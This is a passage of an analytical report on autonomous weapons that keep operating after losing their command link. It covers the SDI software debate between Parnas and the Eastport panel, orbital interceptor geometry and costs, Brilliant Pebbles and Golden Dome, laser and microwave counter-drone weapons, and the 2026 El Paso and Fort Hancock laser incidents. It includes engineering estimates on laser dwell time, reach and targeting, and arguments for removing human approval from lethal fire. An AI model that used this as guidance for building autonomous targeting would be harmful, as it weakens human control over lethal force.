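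| Auterion, Florida | Coordination and final approach to assigned targets | No reported loss | Manufacturer |
| CODE | Coordination, search and mock attacks | Degraded or cut | DARPA |

Wartime use has proved that uncrewed systems can perform two demanding tasks after losing their link, continuing along a route and finishing an attack on a target that a person selected. The exact success rates are uncertain, but so many soldiers rely on these abilities that they must be real. Stopping, hovering and returning home are also well established.

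Drones have probably chosen targets without a link in combat, and cheap computers can do this at least sometimes. No public record shows how often such drones choose the wrong target. Groups of about three drones have coordinated successfully in combat, with radio contact between them and people approving the attacks. Outside CODE's partly simulated tests, no public trial has combined coordination, independent target selection and a severed command link.

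The switch from linked to autonomous operation is also largely untested. The Molniyas and the Aero Center quadcopters had no link, and the Swedish drone's link never failed. A fallback fleet would have to distinguish a failed link from a dropout of a few seconds, and then enable autonomous targeting without an operator's approval. If the link came back ten minutes later, the fleet would have to return target selection to its operators, possibly in the middle of an attack.

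## Engineering studies of weapon satellites that act on their own

A satellite built to shoot down missiles has only minutes to act, whether or not an operator can reach it. Engineers therefore argued about autonomous weapons in orbit long before cheap drones existed. The debate followed a March 1983 speech in which President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars.

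The Eastport Study Group, a panel of computer scientists, advised the programme on the software it would need. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes a defence that would attack missiles at every stage of flight. For the first few minutes, the burning engines make a missile easy to see, and one hit destroys all its warheads. The missile then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit the warheads, as they re-enter the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds. Software would have to spot the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check which shots had worked.

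### Parnas's case against trusting the software

In the eight short essays of *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, David Parnas (1985) explained why he had just resigned from the panel. He argued that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting this particular program. He had no objection to defence research and had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft.

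Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. If a beam holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 15, because a small change in load causes a small change in bending. Engineers cannot be as confident about software, since one changed input can send a program down a path that nobody has tried. Programmers cope by testing a program, releasing it with faults and fixing it as people use it. Parnas recalled programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks carrying computers in Vietnam that had debugging notes on their walls. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack to test missile-defence software, and a real attack would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

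The programmers wouldn't even know exactly what to write. The right way to filter sensor noise or recognise a missile depends on how the enemy's weapons behave, and the enemy can change that on the day. Nor could anyone predict which computers and links would survive the opening attack. Parnas had seen programs keep working after partial failures only where four conditions held:

- past experience showed which failures were likely;
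- failures were rare and independent of one another;
- the system had capacity to spare;
- a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

He thought missile defence met none of them. A fleet of attack drones does better on the last two, because its designers can add spare drones and a late attack on a parked truck may still succeed. But the fleet does just as badly on independence, because one jammer causes many failures at once.

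Some of Parnas's argument is now dated. Every mathematical proof of a program's correctness that he had seen covered well under 500 lines of code, but in 2009 an Australian team completed one for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had nearly 9,000. Such a proof still shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas pointed out that nobody has a reliable specification of the enemy's next missile. He also distrusted the artificial intelligence of his day because its hand-written rules made programs hard to predict. Modern neural networks learn from examples instead, but their failures are no easier to predict.

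Other experts were more hopeful. Frederick Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, saw no reason why existing methods couldn't produce the software SDI needed. Solomon Buchsbaum of AT&T's Bell Laboratories cited the American telephone network as proof that large distributed systems can be reliable. But the network's designers told Congress that new telephone equipment rarely worked reliably at first, despite rigorous tests. It became reliable through use, which missile defence wouldn't get. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically the first time it ran in a war.

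### The Eastport reply

The remaining members of the panel agreed that any program this large would contain errors, but still thought the job feasible if the satellites and the software were designed together. The contractors who briefed them had chosen sensors and weapons first, and treated the software as something to add later for less than 5 per cent of the cost.

The Eastport Study Group's main proposal was to reduce coordination among the satellites. It compared missile defence to an army, whose commander-in-chief doesn't direct every soldier, rather than to the "single organism" described in a magazine article, which would time millions of actions in milliseconds. Satellites within a few hundred kilometres of one another would form a battle group, exchange detailed measurements perhaps every hundredth of a second, and send a summary up the chain of command about once a second. Coordination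 over longer distances could be slower still, because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals and a weapon doesn't immediately need data on missiles beyond its range.

The panel also estimated, from a preliminary analysis backed by simulations, that weapon satellites choosing targets from their own sensor data would need only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. This penalty is much smaller than in the earlier example of 20 interceptors, where random choice let about seven of 20 drones through. That is probably because satellites in different places have different missiles nearby, so their choices overlap less. The panel published few details of the analysis, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

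Independence would also make the system easier to test. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect about 800 hits from 1,000 such missiles, provided that one failure doesn't cause another. The Eastport Study Group wanted to test one battle group and infer in the same way how the rest would perform. Different companies would supply different parts, so that a mistake in one was unlikely to appear in all. If groups shared information, the software could use it when it arrived but work without it.

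This comes close to the fallback, but with the large difference that people would still have to authorise the release of weapons. Headquarters could arm some groups and leave others unarmed. A group that lost contact before receiving authorisation would have no permission to fire.

### Parnas's answer

Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, still argued that nobody could verify the software by actual use, so the country could never rely on it enough to give up nuclear deterrence. He had made the same case in a 1985 debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology against two members of the panel, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the debate, summarises it as Parnas arguing that engineers couldn't test the system and Seitz replying that they could build it. Bowyer thinks Parnas won, because how engineers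 organise a system doesn't matter if they can't check that it meets its requirements.

That criticism is slightly unfair to the panel, because its report does explain how to test the system in parts. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz complained that Parnas was responding to his own concerns and not to their report.

The disagreement is about whether the parts would fail independently. Tests on a few satellites can reveal that one in five has a bad valve, but not that every satellite would misread a new kind of booster the enemy has kept hidden. Buying from several companies helps less than the panel hoped. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor. In a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they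 would have if their failures were independent.

Parnas was right about this, but the conclusion matters more for some purposes than others. A defence that replaces deterrence has to work the first time, while one that only makes an attacker less sure of success can be useful even if it may fail. The Eastport Study Group expected early versions only to create that uncertainty. This reasoning doesn't justify accepting a weapon that might fire at the wrong target.

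### Why most of the satellites are always in the wrong place

Whoever writes the software, a defence in orbit also has to overcome geometry:

1. A satellite in low orbit crosses the ground at about 7 kilometres a second and circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half. If its weapon can reach 2,000 kilometres, a launch site stays in range for at most nine and a half minutes on each pass.
2. The Earth turns underneath it. At the equator, the next pass is about 2,600 kilometres further west, so the satellite may not come near the same site again for hours.
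3. A satellite 36,000 kilometres up can stay above one point on the equator, but an interceptor flying down from there at 4 kilometres a second would take two and a half hours.
4. Planners therefore have to spread satellites around the planet so that one is always close enough. A weapon with a reach of r kilometres covers roughly r² ÷ 4R² of the Earth's surface, where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. For a reach of 2,000 kilometres, that is 2.5 per cent, the figure the Eastport Study Group used. Forty satellites must orbit for each one in position.

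Engineers call the ratio of all the defence's satellites to those within range of a launch the absentee ratio. An attacker can exploit it by launching everything from one place. The panel estimated that even missiles spread over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres would face only about 10 per cent of the satellites while their engines were burning. Adding satellites doesn't change the ratio, because doubling the total doubles the number out of range as well as the number in range.

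The 2,000-kilometre reach was generous for an interceptor that has to fly to its target. A solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If the defence needs 60 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, an interceptor averaging 4 kilometres a second has 120 seconds left and can travel 480 kilometres, or less if there is any further delay.

| Delay before the interceptor leaves | Time left to fly | Reach | Satellites in orbit for each one in range |
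|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 480 km | about 700 |
| 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 360 km | about 1,250 |
| 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 240 km | about 2,800 |

These calculations leave out the satellite's height, the time it takes to accelerate and the denser coverage that tilted orbits give to some latitudes. The pattern still holds, because the area covered depends on the square of the reach. Giving a person 30 seconds to decide raises the number of satellites needed by nearly 80 per cent. Designers of orbital interceptors are therefore under pressure to remove the human decision even when the command link works. This reason for autonomy is separate from the fallback argument, which concerns failed links.

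The American Physical Society, the main US association of physicists, published a much more careful estimate in 2025. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* found that countering a rapid salvo of ten Hwasong-18s, North Korean solid-fuel missiles, would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit, or 1,600 per missile. If North Korea added one missile to the salvo, the United States would have to add about 1,600 interceptors. The two countries would spend the same amount on these additions only if a missile cost about 1,600 times as much as an interceptor.

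### Brilliant Pebbles

SDI's planners first wanted to put about ten interceptors on each of a few hundred large satellites. Critics saw that the Soviet Union could destroy these satellites before launching its missiles. Lowell Wood and Edward Teller, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, promoted an alternative called Brilliant Pebbles, in which every interceptor would orbit separately with its own sensors, computer and engine. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1987 and says it originally called for 10,000 interceptors, about as many as the Starlink internet satellites now in orbit.

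The interceptors would have stayed inactive until people released them. After that, each could look for rising missiles, choose one and steer into it without further instructions, so the system could keep working if headquarters was lost in the middle of a battle. If the enemy cut the link before the release order, all 10,000 interceptors would stay inactive. The designers could have made them arm themselves after a long enough loss of contact, but then a broken transmitter might have armed them in peacetime.

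Two groups of outside advisers, JASON and the Defense Science Board, reviewed Brilliant Pebbles in 1989. Neither found a fundamental technical flaw, though they wanted more work on how the interceptors would cope with Soviet countermeasures. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, was more critical in 1992, reporting that estimates of the system's performance rested on many unproven assumptions. Of three test flights between 1990 and 1992, the first and third failed, the second partly succeeded, and none hit a target.

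The end of the Cold War had already reduced the plan to about 1,000 interceptors for use against small attacks, and the Clinton administration cancelled it in 1993 for financial and political reasons. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea would have worked.

Related hardware reached space in 1994 on Clementine, a probe that mapped the Moon with lightweight sensors developed for missile defence. After the mapping, a computer fault made its thrusters fire until the fuel ran out. Such a fault could have been a common-mode failure among 10,000 identical interceptors.

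### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived space-based interceptors in January 2025 as part of a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that would also use ground-based weapons. The space-based interceptors are still at the prototype stage. The US Space Force said in April 2026 that it had signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies and aimed to demonstrate an early version in 2028. Lockheed Martin had already named 2028 as its target for a test in orbit. Pimpale notes that the planned number of interceptors isn't public.

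Trump said in May 2025 that the whole shield would cost $175 billion, and the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, raised the figure to $185 billion in March 2026. Two months later the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that met the president's original order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In 2025 the same office had estimated that orbiting interceptors alone would cost $161 billion to $542 billion, for a constellation that could stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea.

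Guetlein said in July 2025 that engineers had proved the physics of such interceptors, but not that they could build them economically or in sufficient numbers. Numbers are the difficulty because of the absentee ratio. A test in 2028 could show that one interceptor can hit one rising missile. It would give no evidence about a salvo, and it would show what the interceptors do without a command link only if the testers cut the link.

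### One hundred thousand interceptors

Pimpale argues that AI could make the numbers affordable. The essay imagines a country in the mid-2030s that strikes first at a rival's nuclear forces and then has to stop the few missiles that survive, most likely from a submarine it failed to find. AI would do nearly all the design, programming and management, which leaves materials and factory work as the main expenses. For 100,000 interceptors, the sum is:

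- Launch: 100,000 interceptors × 1,000 kilograms × $100 a kilogram = $10 billion. This assumes that SpaceX can reuse its Starship rocket cheaply.
- Manufacture: 100,000 interceptors × $100,000 = $10 billion.

The total of $20 billion is small beside an American defence budget of more than $800 billion a year.

Nobody has achieved either price. Pimpale adjusts a 1988 government estimate for Brilliant Pebbles for inflation and gets $0.88 million to $1.47 million per interceptor. At that price, 100,000 would cost $88 billion to $147 billion, and launching them at the current $1,600 a kilogram would add $160 billion. AI, mass production and a new rocket would together have to cut the total by more than 90 per cent to reach $20 billion. That figure also leaves out replacements. If interceptors lasted five years, roughly the design life of a Starlink satellite, the country would have to launch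 20,000 a year to maintain the constellation.

AI helps least with manufacturing, which would take longest. Pimpale concedes that good designs won't by themselves produce hundreds of thousands of interceptors on schedule, because manufacturing depends on practical knowledge that AI may lack. If a Starship carried 100 tonnes, putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would take 1,000 flights. Rivals would see the launches and could respond by building more missiles or massing their submarines.

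Pimpale's estimate of coverage is more cautious than it needs to be. It assumes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors, so 100,000 would stop ten fired from the same place. At the American Physical Society's ratio of 1,600 interceptors per missile, 100,000 could stop about 62. But Pimpale also assumes that submarines fire only about one missile a minute, which would give the defence time to recover because the interceptors overhead change every minute and a half. That interval is based on a reach of about 320 kilometres, which the 1,600 ratio implies if satellites are evenly spread. The defence couldn't count on a slow salvo, since a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in under four minutes in a 1991 exercise.

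The essay deals mainly with cost, and cheaper satellites don't resolve Parnas's objection about the software. AI could write the software faster and test it in millions of simulated battles, which the Eastport panel would have welcomed. But people or AI systems would have to invent the enemy's behaviour in those simulations, and the real enemy could still act differently.

### Satellites that already steer themselves

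Civilian satellites offer the best evidence that software can control thousands of spacecraft without a person approving each action. SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made 144,404 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between December 2024 and May 2025. With about 7,000 satellites in orbit, that is about one manoeuvre per satellite every nine days.

Starlink satellites plan and carry out their own manoeuvres, but they depend on warnings from the ground. Radars and telescopes track other objects, computers predict close approaches, and SpaceX sends the warnings to the satellites. Without fresh warnings, the predictions would within days become too inaccurate to use, because the thin air at that height slows satellites by varying amounts. Starlink is therefore good evidence that software can act on information from the ground, but it provides little evidence that a satellite could find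 a target without that information.

Mistakes in collision avoidance also do much less harm. Many operators move a satellite when the chance of a collision reaches about 1 in 10,000, and SpaceX acts at far lower risks, so in nearly every case there would have been no collision anyway. That is sensible when a false alarm uses only a little fuel, but the same rate of false alarms would be disastrous in a weapon.

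Operators have had trouble coordinating even in peacetime. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept staff from seeing messages about the rising risk. In 2021 the satellite company OneWeb told American regulators that SpaceX had turned off automatic collision avoidance on one of its satellites so that OneWeb could move its own satellite past it. SpaceX disputed that there had been a near miss. The same year, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had been forced to dodge Starlink satellites twice.

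The OneWeb case is the most relevant to the fallback. Two satellites on a collision course can steer into each other if each dodges without knowing the other's plan. The companies avoided this because people on each side could talk and one side could switch its software off, options that rival weapon constellations would not have in a war.

### With no centre to destroy

Spreading control across a constellation removes the single target whose loss would disable the whole system. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that many small computers with separate software would be less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one powerful central machine. The Eastport Study Group gave the example of a nuclear explosion that erases one satellite's memory. The other satellites would keep working while the damaged one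 rebuilt its records from new sensor data.

But an attacker needs to destroy only the few interceptors within reach of the launch site at that moment, not the whole constellation. Those satellites also can't be concealed, because at about room temperature they stand out in infrared against a sky close to absolute zero.

False warnings may be harder to handle without contact with headquarters. From orbit, a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can look much like a missile in its first minute, and there were about 260 attempts to reach orbit in 2024. Headquarters can check a launch against published schedules or telephone the country concerned, but an isolated interceptor has only the information its operators loaded before the link failed. The panel's proposed weapons couldn't reach the ground, so a mistaken shot would do no damage there. Withholding authority to fire in peacetime would prevent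 most such accidents. The risk would then be concentrated in crises, when commanders are most likely to have given that authority and a rival is most likely to mistake the loss of a rocket for the start of an attack.

A fault in shared software can also disable a decentralised system. In July 2025 Starlink went down around the world for about two and a half hours, although thousands of its satellites were healthy. SpaceX blamed a failure of internal software in its core network. Interceptors that choose their own targets could avoid that particular fault because they wouldn't need a core network, but they would still all run the same program. The Eastport panel wanted different suppliers for this reason. That conflicts with Pimpale's price of $100,000, which depends on making one design in enormous numbers.

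Interceptors that hit missiles early, while they are still rising, avoid the decoys those missiles release later. An enemy can still launch cheap rockets whose flames resemble a missile's, and each one that draws an interceptor leaves a gap in the defence overhead. Once warheads are coasting through space, light decoys follow the same path. If the interceptors all carry identical sensors that can't tell the two apart, having them vote won't help. SDI researchers hoped a laser pulse would push a light decoy slightly off course while barely moving a warhead.

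## Engineering and field evidence on directed-energy weapons

Lasers and microwave weapons look well suited to fighting without a command link because their beams reach their targets almost instantly and the weapons can fire for as long as they have power and cooling. But a laser beam that misses keeps going, and operators often depend on others to tell them whose aircraft they are aiming at and what is flying behind it.

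### How a laser brings down a drone

A laser weapon heats one spot on its target until something fails. *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* (Cook, 2026) describes Ukrainian lasers that stay on a fixed point of a drone until the parts inside overheat. The time this takes, called the dwell time, depends on how much power reaches the target and the size of the area it hits.

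Even a perfect mirror can't focus light to a point, because light waves spread as they travel. The standard estimate of the spot's diameter is

d ≈ 2.44 × λ × R ÷ D

where λ is the wavelength, R the range and D the diameter of the mirror. A ground laser with a wavelength of 1.06 micrometres and a 0.3-metre mirror makes a spot about 4 centimetres wide at 5 kilometres. At 10 kilometres the spot is twice as wide and has four times the area, so a drone that fails after five seconds at the shorter range would take 20.

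The 20-second figure assumes perfectly clear air. Fog, dust and cloud scatter the beam, and turbulence blurs it. If haze removes half the light over the first 5 kilometres and half of the rest over the next 5, only a quarter reaches the target and the time rises to 80 seconds. A powerful beam also heats the air it passes through, which bends the light outwards, so each increase in power adds less at the target.

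Cooling sets another limit. Yehoshua Kalisky of Israel's Institute for National Security Studies says in Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* that such lasers turn only about 30 per cent of their energy into light. A 100-kilowatt laser therefore needs about 333 kilowatts and produces about 233 kilowatts of heat, which the weapon must remove while it fires.

A laser can also attack only one target at a time. Drones flying at 180 kilometres an hour cross 5 kilometres in 100 seconds. If each takes five seconds to destroy, one laser can stop at most 20, and fewer when it also needs time to turn between targets. Kalisky expects more powerful lasers to ease this problem, and says American engineers are aiming for 500 kilowatts. A laser that powerful could cut the time needed to destroy each drone from five seconds to about one, but it would produce nearly 1.2 megawatts of heat.

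### Why a laser in orbit is much harder

Designers of orbital lasers in the 1980s favoured chemical lasers, which burn fuel for energy and can emit light at about 2.7 micrometres. The table compares the ground laser above with an orbital chemical laser whose 10-metre mirror would be wider than the 6.5-metre one on the James Webb Space Telescope.

| | Ground laser | Orbital laser |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 1.06 micrometres | 2.7 micrometres |
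| Mirror | 0.3 m | 10 m |
| Range | 5 km | 1,000 km |
| Spot diameter | about 4 cm | about 66 cm |
| Spot area | about 15 cm² | about 3,400 cm² |
| Power for the same intensity | 100 kW | about 23 MW |

Even with its large mirror, the orbital laser spreads its light over an area more than 200 times as large as the ground laser does. Kalisky says American chemical lasers reached one megawatt before the project ended for budget reasons. At that power, a target that fails after five seconds under the ground laser would last about two minutes under the orbital one. A solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes and is tougher than a drone.

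A 23-megawatt electric laser in space would need about 78 megawatts of power, hundreds of times what the International Space Station's solar panels supply. It would also have to radiate 55 megawatts of heat, since space has no air or water to carry the heat away. A chemical laser can vent much of its heat with its exhaust, but it stops working when its fuel runs out, so it lacks the unlimited shots that make lasers attractive as a fallback.

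Aiming from orbit is also harder. Britain's DragonFire laser can hit a £1 coin a kilometre away, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*. At 1,000 kilometres, the same angular error would shift the beam by about 23 metres. An orbital laser would have to aim about 35 times more precisely to keep a 66-centimetre spot in place.

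The United States tried to shorten the range by putting a chemical laser on a Boeing 747. The laser destroyed a missile in a 2010 test, but the Pentagon cancelled the programme the next year. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the plan would have required 10 to 20 aircraft, costing about $1.5 billion each, to circle inside enemy airspace. For now, any fallback that uses lasers must rely on short-range weapons on ships, vehicles and bases.

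### Microwaves

A microwave weapon emits radio energy that creates currents in a drone's wiring, disrupting or burning out its electronics. According to Army Recognition, a laser's narrow beam must stay on one target, while microwaves cover an area and can disable several drones at once.

The difference follows from the spot formula. Microwaves with a 10-centimetre wavelength, sent from a 2-metre antenna, spread to about 120 metres across at 1 kilometre, so aiming is easy and a whole swarm may fit inside the beam. The American company Epirus said its Leonidas weapon stopped 49 quadcopters with a single burst in August 2025. Microwaves also work on fibre-optic drones, which are immune to jamming but still contain electronics.

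The wide beam is also the main drawback, because it hits any friendly drone flying among hostile ones. Its power falls quickly with distance, and a well-shielded drone may survive. Outsiders can check little of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Directed Energy Weapons, and More from CRS* (2018) quotes a congressional report that calls public examination of most American microwave programmes "problematic" because of secrecy.

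### What was in service or on trial in late 2026

Israel's Iron Beam is a 100-kilowatt laser. Its designer, Rafael, advertises a range of several kilometres. The Israeli military received the first operational system on 28 December 2025, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025). Globes reported in March 2026 that the military had hardly used it, although dozens of drones had crossed the northern border. Soldiers shot some down from helicopters or with assault rifles. Officers told The Jerusalem Post that Israel had too few Iron Beam units for them to be widely effective.

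The Jerusalem Post also credits Iron Beam with shooting down about 40 Hezbollah drones in 2024, but the Israel Ministry of Defense says the lasers used in that fighting were other Rafael models, and describes Iron Beam as more powerful and still in development. The shootdowns are therefore good evidence that lasers work in combat, but little evidence of how well Iron Beam performs.

The US Navy's HELIOS laser has a 60-kilowatt beam. Kyiv Post reports that only one ship, the destroyer USS Preble, carries it, and that it shot down at least one drone in 2024. TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing* reports that it shot down four more in a 2025 demonstration, according to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The first operational American laser weapon dates to 2014 and was also on a single ship (DiMascio and Feickert, *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons*).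 *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy's top officer ordered faster delivery of laser weapons in September 2026.

Britain's DragonFire laser is in the 50-kilowatt class, according to UK Defence Journal, and its range is secret. In trials it shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour, and the Royal Navy plans to put it on a destroyer in 2027. These reported successes don't establish a hit rate, and weather also affects how well lasers work.

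Ukraine began using a laser called Blysk in November 2026, and an adviser to the president's office said on 25 November that it had shot down a jet-powered Geran, a Russian attack drone. Blysk's maker gives its range as up to 1 kilometre. Israel had already used a laser to destroy a drone in war two years earlier, so the "world first" in Cook's headline must refer to something else.

The US Army has tested a smaller laser, the roughly 20-kilowatt LOCUST, and said in October 2026 that it wanted modular lasers that fit ordinary vehicles (Trevithick 2026, *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons*). That plan comes closest to a decentralised fleet of beam weapons. Air University reports that the Pentagon has chosen US bases for a pilot programme with lasers and microwaves. In Aviation Week's *Directed Energy Proven, Ready To Scale, Pentagon Official Says*, an official argues that the technology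 is ready and the armed services only have to buy it. The evidence supports the claim that the technology is ready for use against small drones at short range in good weather, but nobody has yet shown what a large number of these weapons would do in a long campaign.

### Warning, tracks, identification and permission

A laser's telescope covers only a tiny patch of sky, so it usually needs another source to locate the target first. According to Tom's Hardware, DragonFire's turret has its own cameras and a second laser for tracking. These should let it follow a target once it has found one, but the first warning would normally come from the ship's radar. HELIOS works within Aegis, the system that connects an American destroyer's radars and weapons, according to 19FortyFive.

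A shipboard laser gets its warnings and tracks from other systems on the same ship, so the radar, laser and crew can still work together if the ship loses contact with headquarters. Iron Beam is more vulnerable to a lost connection. It belongs to the Israeli air force's air-defence network, according to Army Recognition, so a unit that was cut off would also lose warnings from distant radars. It might still hit targets that its own sensors could find, but it would find them later.

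Permission to fire a laser can be given in advance, so that a crew doesn't need a link to headquarters for every shot. In April 2026 the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration signed an agreement on the use of counter-drone lasers at the US-Mexico border. It allows pre-approved use under defined conditions, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026).

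Identification is the hardest of the four to do without. A good camera can distinguish an airliner from a quadcopter but can't show who owns the quadcopter, especially when both sides buy the same model. Friendly drones can carry a transmitter that answers a coded challenge. This needs no contact with headquarters, but it requires a working radio on the drone, and heavy jamming may block that too.

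### Where the beam goes when it misses

Unlike a shell, which falls to the ground, a laser beam that misses its target continues in a straight line and gradually widens past its focus. If the 100-kilowatt ground laser is focused at 5 kilometres and misses, then, ignoring losses in the air, the beam 10 kilometres beyond the focus is about 60 centimetres wide and about 260 times as intense as sunlight, which could injure a pilot's eyes. At 500 kilometres it is about 30 metres wide and a tenth as intense as sunlight. That is too weak to burn a satellite, but a satellite's telescope could concentrate the light enough to damage its camera.

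American practice is therefore to clear laser firings beforehand. A 2008 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2008) told the whole Department of Defense to coordinate its laser activity with the Laser Clearinghouse, an office that checks whether a beam might cross a satellite. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Laser tagged* describes the procedure for a laser that will fire above the horizon:

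1. The laser's operators send in its location, the start and end times, and the part of the sky where it will point.
2. The Clearinghouse compares this with the predicted positions of satellites.
3. It sends back the windows of time in which the laser may fire.

Clearing laser firings in advance works well for an experiment with a fixed schedule. But a drone could come at any time and from any direction, so a weapon would need constantly updated firing windows for the whole sky. NOIRLab, which runs American observatories that use lasers, reports that growing satellite constellations are making clearance harder even for astronomers.

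A laser that lost its link could keep using the latest satellite predictions it had stored, but they would soon be out of date. Starlink satellites alone made about 800 avoidance manoeuvres a day in early 2025, according to SpaceX's figures, and the stored data would not include any made after the link failed. In a war, commanders would probably accept some risk to satellites to save a ship, but an automatic laser would need that decision programmed in before the link failed.

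Aircraft are easier to protect locally, because most airliners broadcast their position. In March 2026 officials tested an Army laser called AMP-HEL at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reports that the laser would not fire when it detected signals from aircraft flying behind its targets. At one point it shut down for no apparent reason, and the testers then found that it had detected an airliner miles away, approaching Albuquerque.

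The testers also fired the laser for several seconds at part of a retired Boeing 767, and defence officials reported no damage. FAA (2026) concluded that such systems pose no undue risk to passenger aircraft. The two agencies haven't released the terms of the agreement that followed.

The shut-off suits the fallback because it needs no command link. But it depends on aircraft broadcasting their presence, which military aircraft often don't do in wartime. An enemy could also imitate an airliner's signal to stop the laser from firing. If the designers let the weapon ignore suspicious signals, it will also ignore some real ones.

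### El Paso and Fort Hancock

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 show that clearance and identification can fail badly even when every link is intact. In the first, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser borrowed from the Pentagon near El Paso. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), the Pentagon had permitted CBP to shoot down what it took for a drug cartel's drone. Bloomberg Government's *El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army’s Struggle to Counter Drones* (2026) identifies the weapon as an Army LOCUST, fired from a site in New Mexico.

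The laser's target seems to have been a party balloon. DefenseScoop reports that officials later identified the object as Mylar balloons, but Funk and Toropin (2026) write in *Our heads are exploding* that the laser hit nothing. In both accounts, the laser did not bring down a cartel drone.

Late on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, a city of nearly 700,000 people, for what it said would be ten days, but reopened it within hours. The Trump administration blamed a cartel drone. According to DW's summary, officials who spoke anonymously to reporters said instead that the FAA feared the laser could endanger aircraft, and that the Army had gone ahead without waiting for a 20 February meeting about the risk.

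On 26 February soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres to the south-east. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to CBP. The agencies said in a joint statement that it was "seemingly threatening" and had been flying in military airspace. According to DroneXL (2026), a preliminary internal report found that CBP hadn't told the military it was launching a drone. The FAA closed more airspace, but this time the closure didn't affect commercial flights.

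At Fort Hancock, the soldiers didn't know that another agency had just launched a drone. No sensor on the laser could have supplied that information, but a telephone call could have. A laser cut off from its headquarters couldn't have received that call, however good its software was. Neither incident involved jamming, and people made both decisions to fire, so the incidents aren't evidence that autonomous software makes mistakes.

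Poor communication between agencies plausibly explains the FAA dispute, and an advocate of the fallback could argue that a single wartime command would do better. That argument is less convincing for Fort Hancock, because armies also lose track of their own drones, and jamming makes that more likely. The El Paso closure also shows the value of a working link, since the FAA could move aircraft out of the way once it knew about the laser.

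Since then, the pressure has been to fire faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that in November 2026 the US defence secretary told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction".

### The case for automatic fire at close range

The case for letting a beam weapon fire on its own is strongest when a ship or base is already under attack. A drone flying at 650 kilometres an hour crosses a laser's 1-kilometre range in five and a half seconds. If the laser needs five seconds to stop the drone, it has to start firing almost as soon as the drone comes within range. Nobody at a distant headquarters could approve that shot in time, even over a perfect link. Official rules make some allowance for this kind of local defence.

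The time a crew has to decide depends on how much warning it gets. If radar picks up the same drone at 10 kilometres, the crew has about 50 seconds to look at it and decide before it comes within range. If jamming removes that warning, the crew loses most of this time. That strengthens the argument for automatic fire, but identification also gets worse under the same conditions.

Several objections to autonomous fleets are weaker for a laser. It stays where its commanders put it and attacks only targets within a few kilometres. A crew beside it can switch it off even when the command link is down. The beam takes seconds to do damage, which leaves a brief chance to stop after a mistake.

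Lasers can also cope better than interceptors with poor coordination, because two lasers that choose the same drone lose only a few seconds before moving on, whereas two interceptors that do so waste one interceptor. At worst, two lasers that always choose the same target are as effective as one. Kalisky says that stopping a whole swarm would take many lasers working in coordination, but simple rules, such as giving each laser its own sector of the sky, would provide much of that coordination without messages between them.

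However, unlimited shots make a software fault more dangerous. A faulty drone does no more harm once it has used its warhead, but a faulty laser connected to a ship's generator can keep firing for days. The laser needs a time limit or a person on site who can switch it off.

During heavy jamming, the objects most likely to fly straight towards a base may be its own drones, since many return home when they lose their link. They may be unable to identify themselves, so an automatic laser that treats every silent, approaching drone as hostile would shoot them down. Commanders can reduce this danger by fixing return routes before launch and setting the laser not to fire at drones on those routes, as long as the drones can still navigate accurately and the enemy doesn't learn the routes.

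## Accidents with automated weapons and what they imply for a fleet

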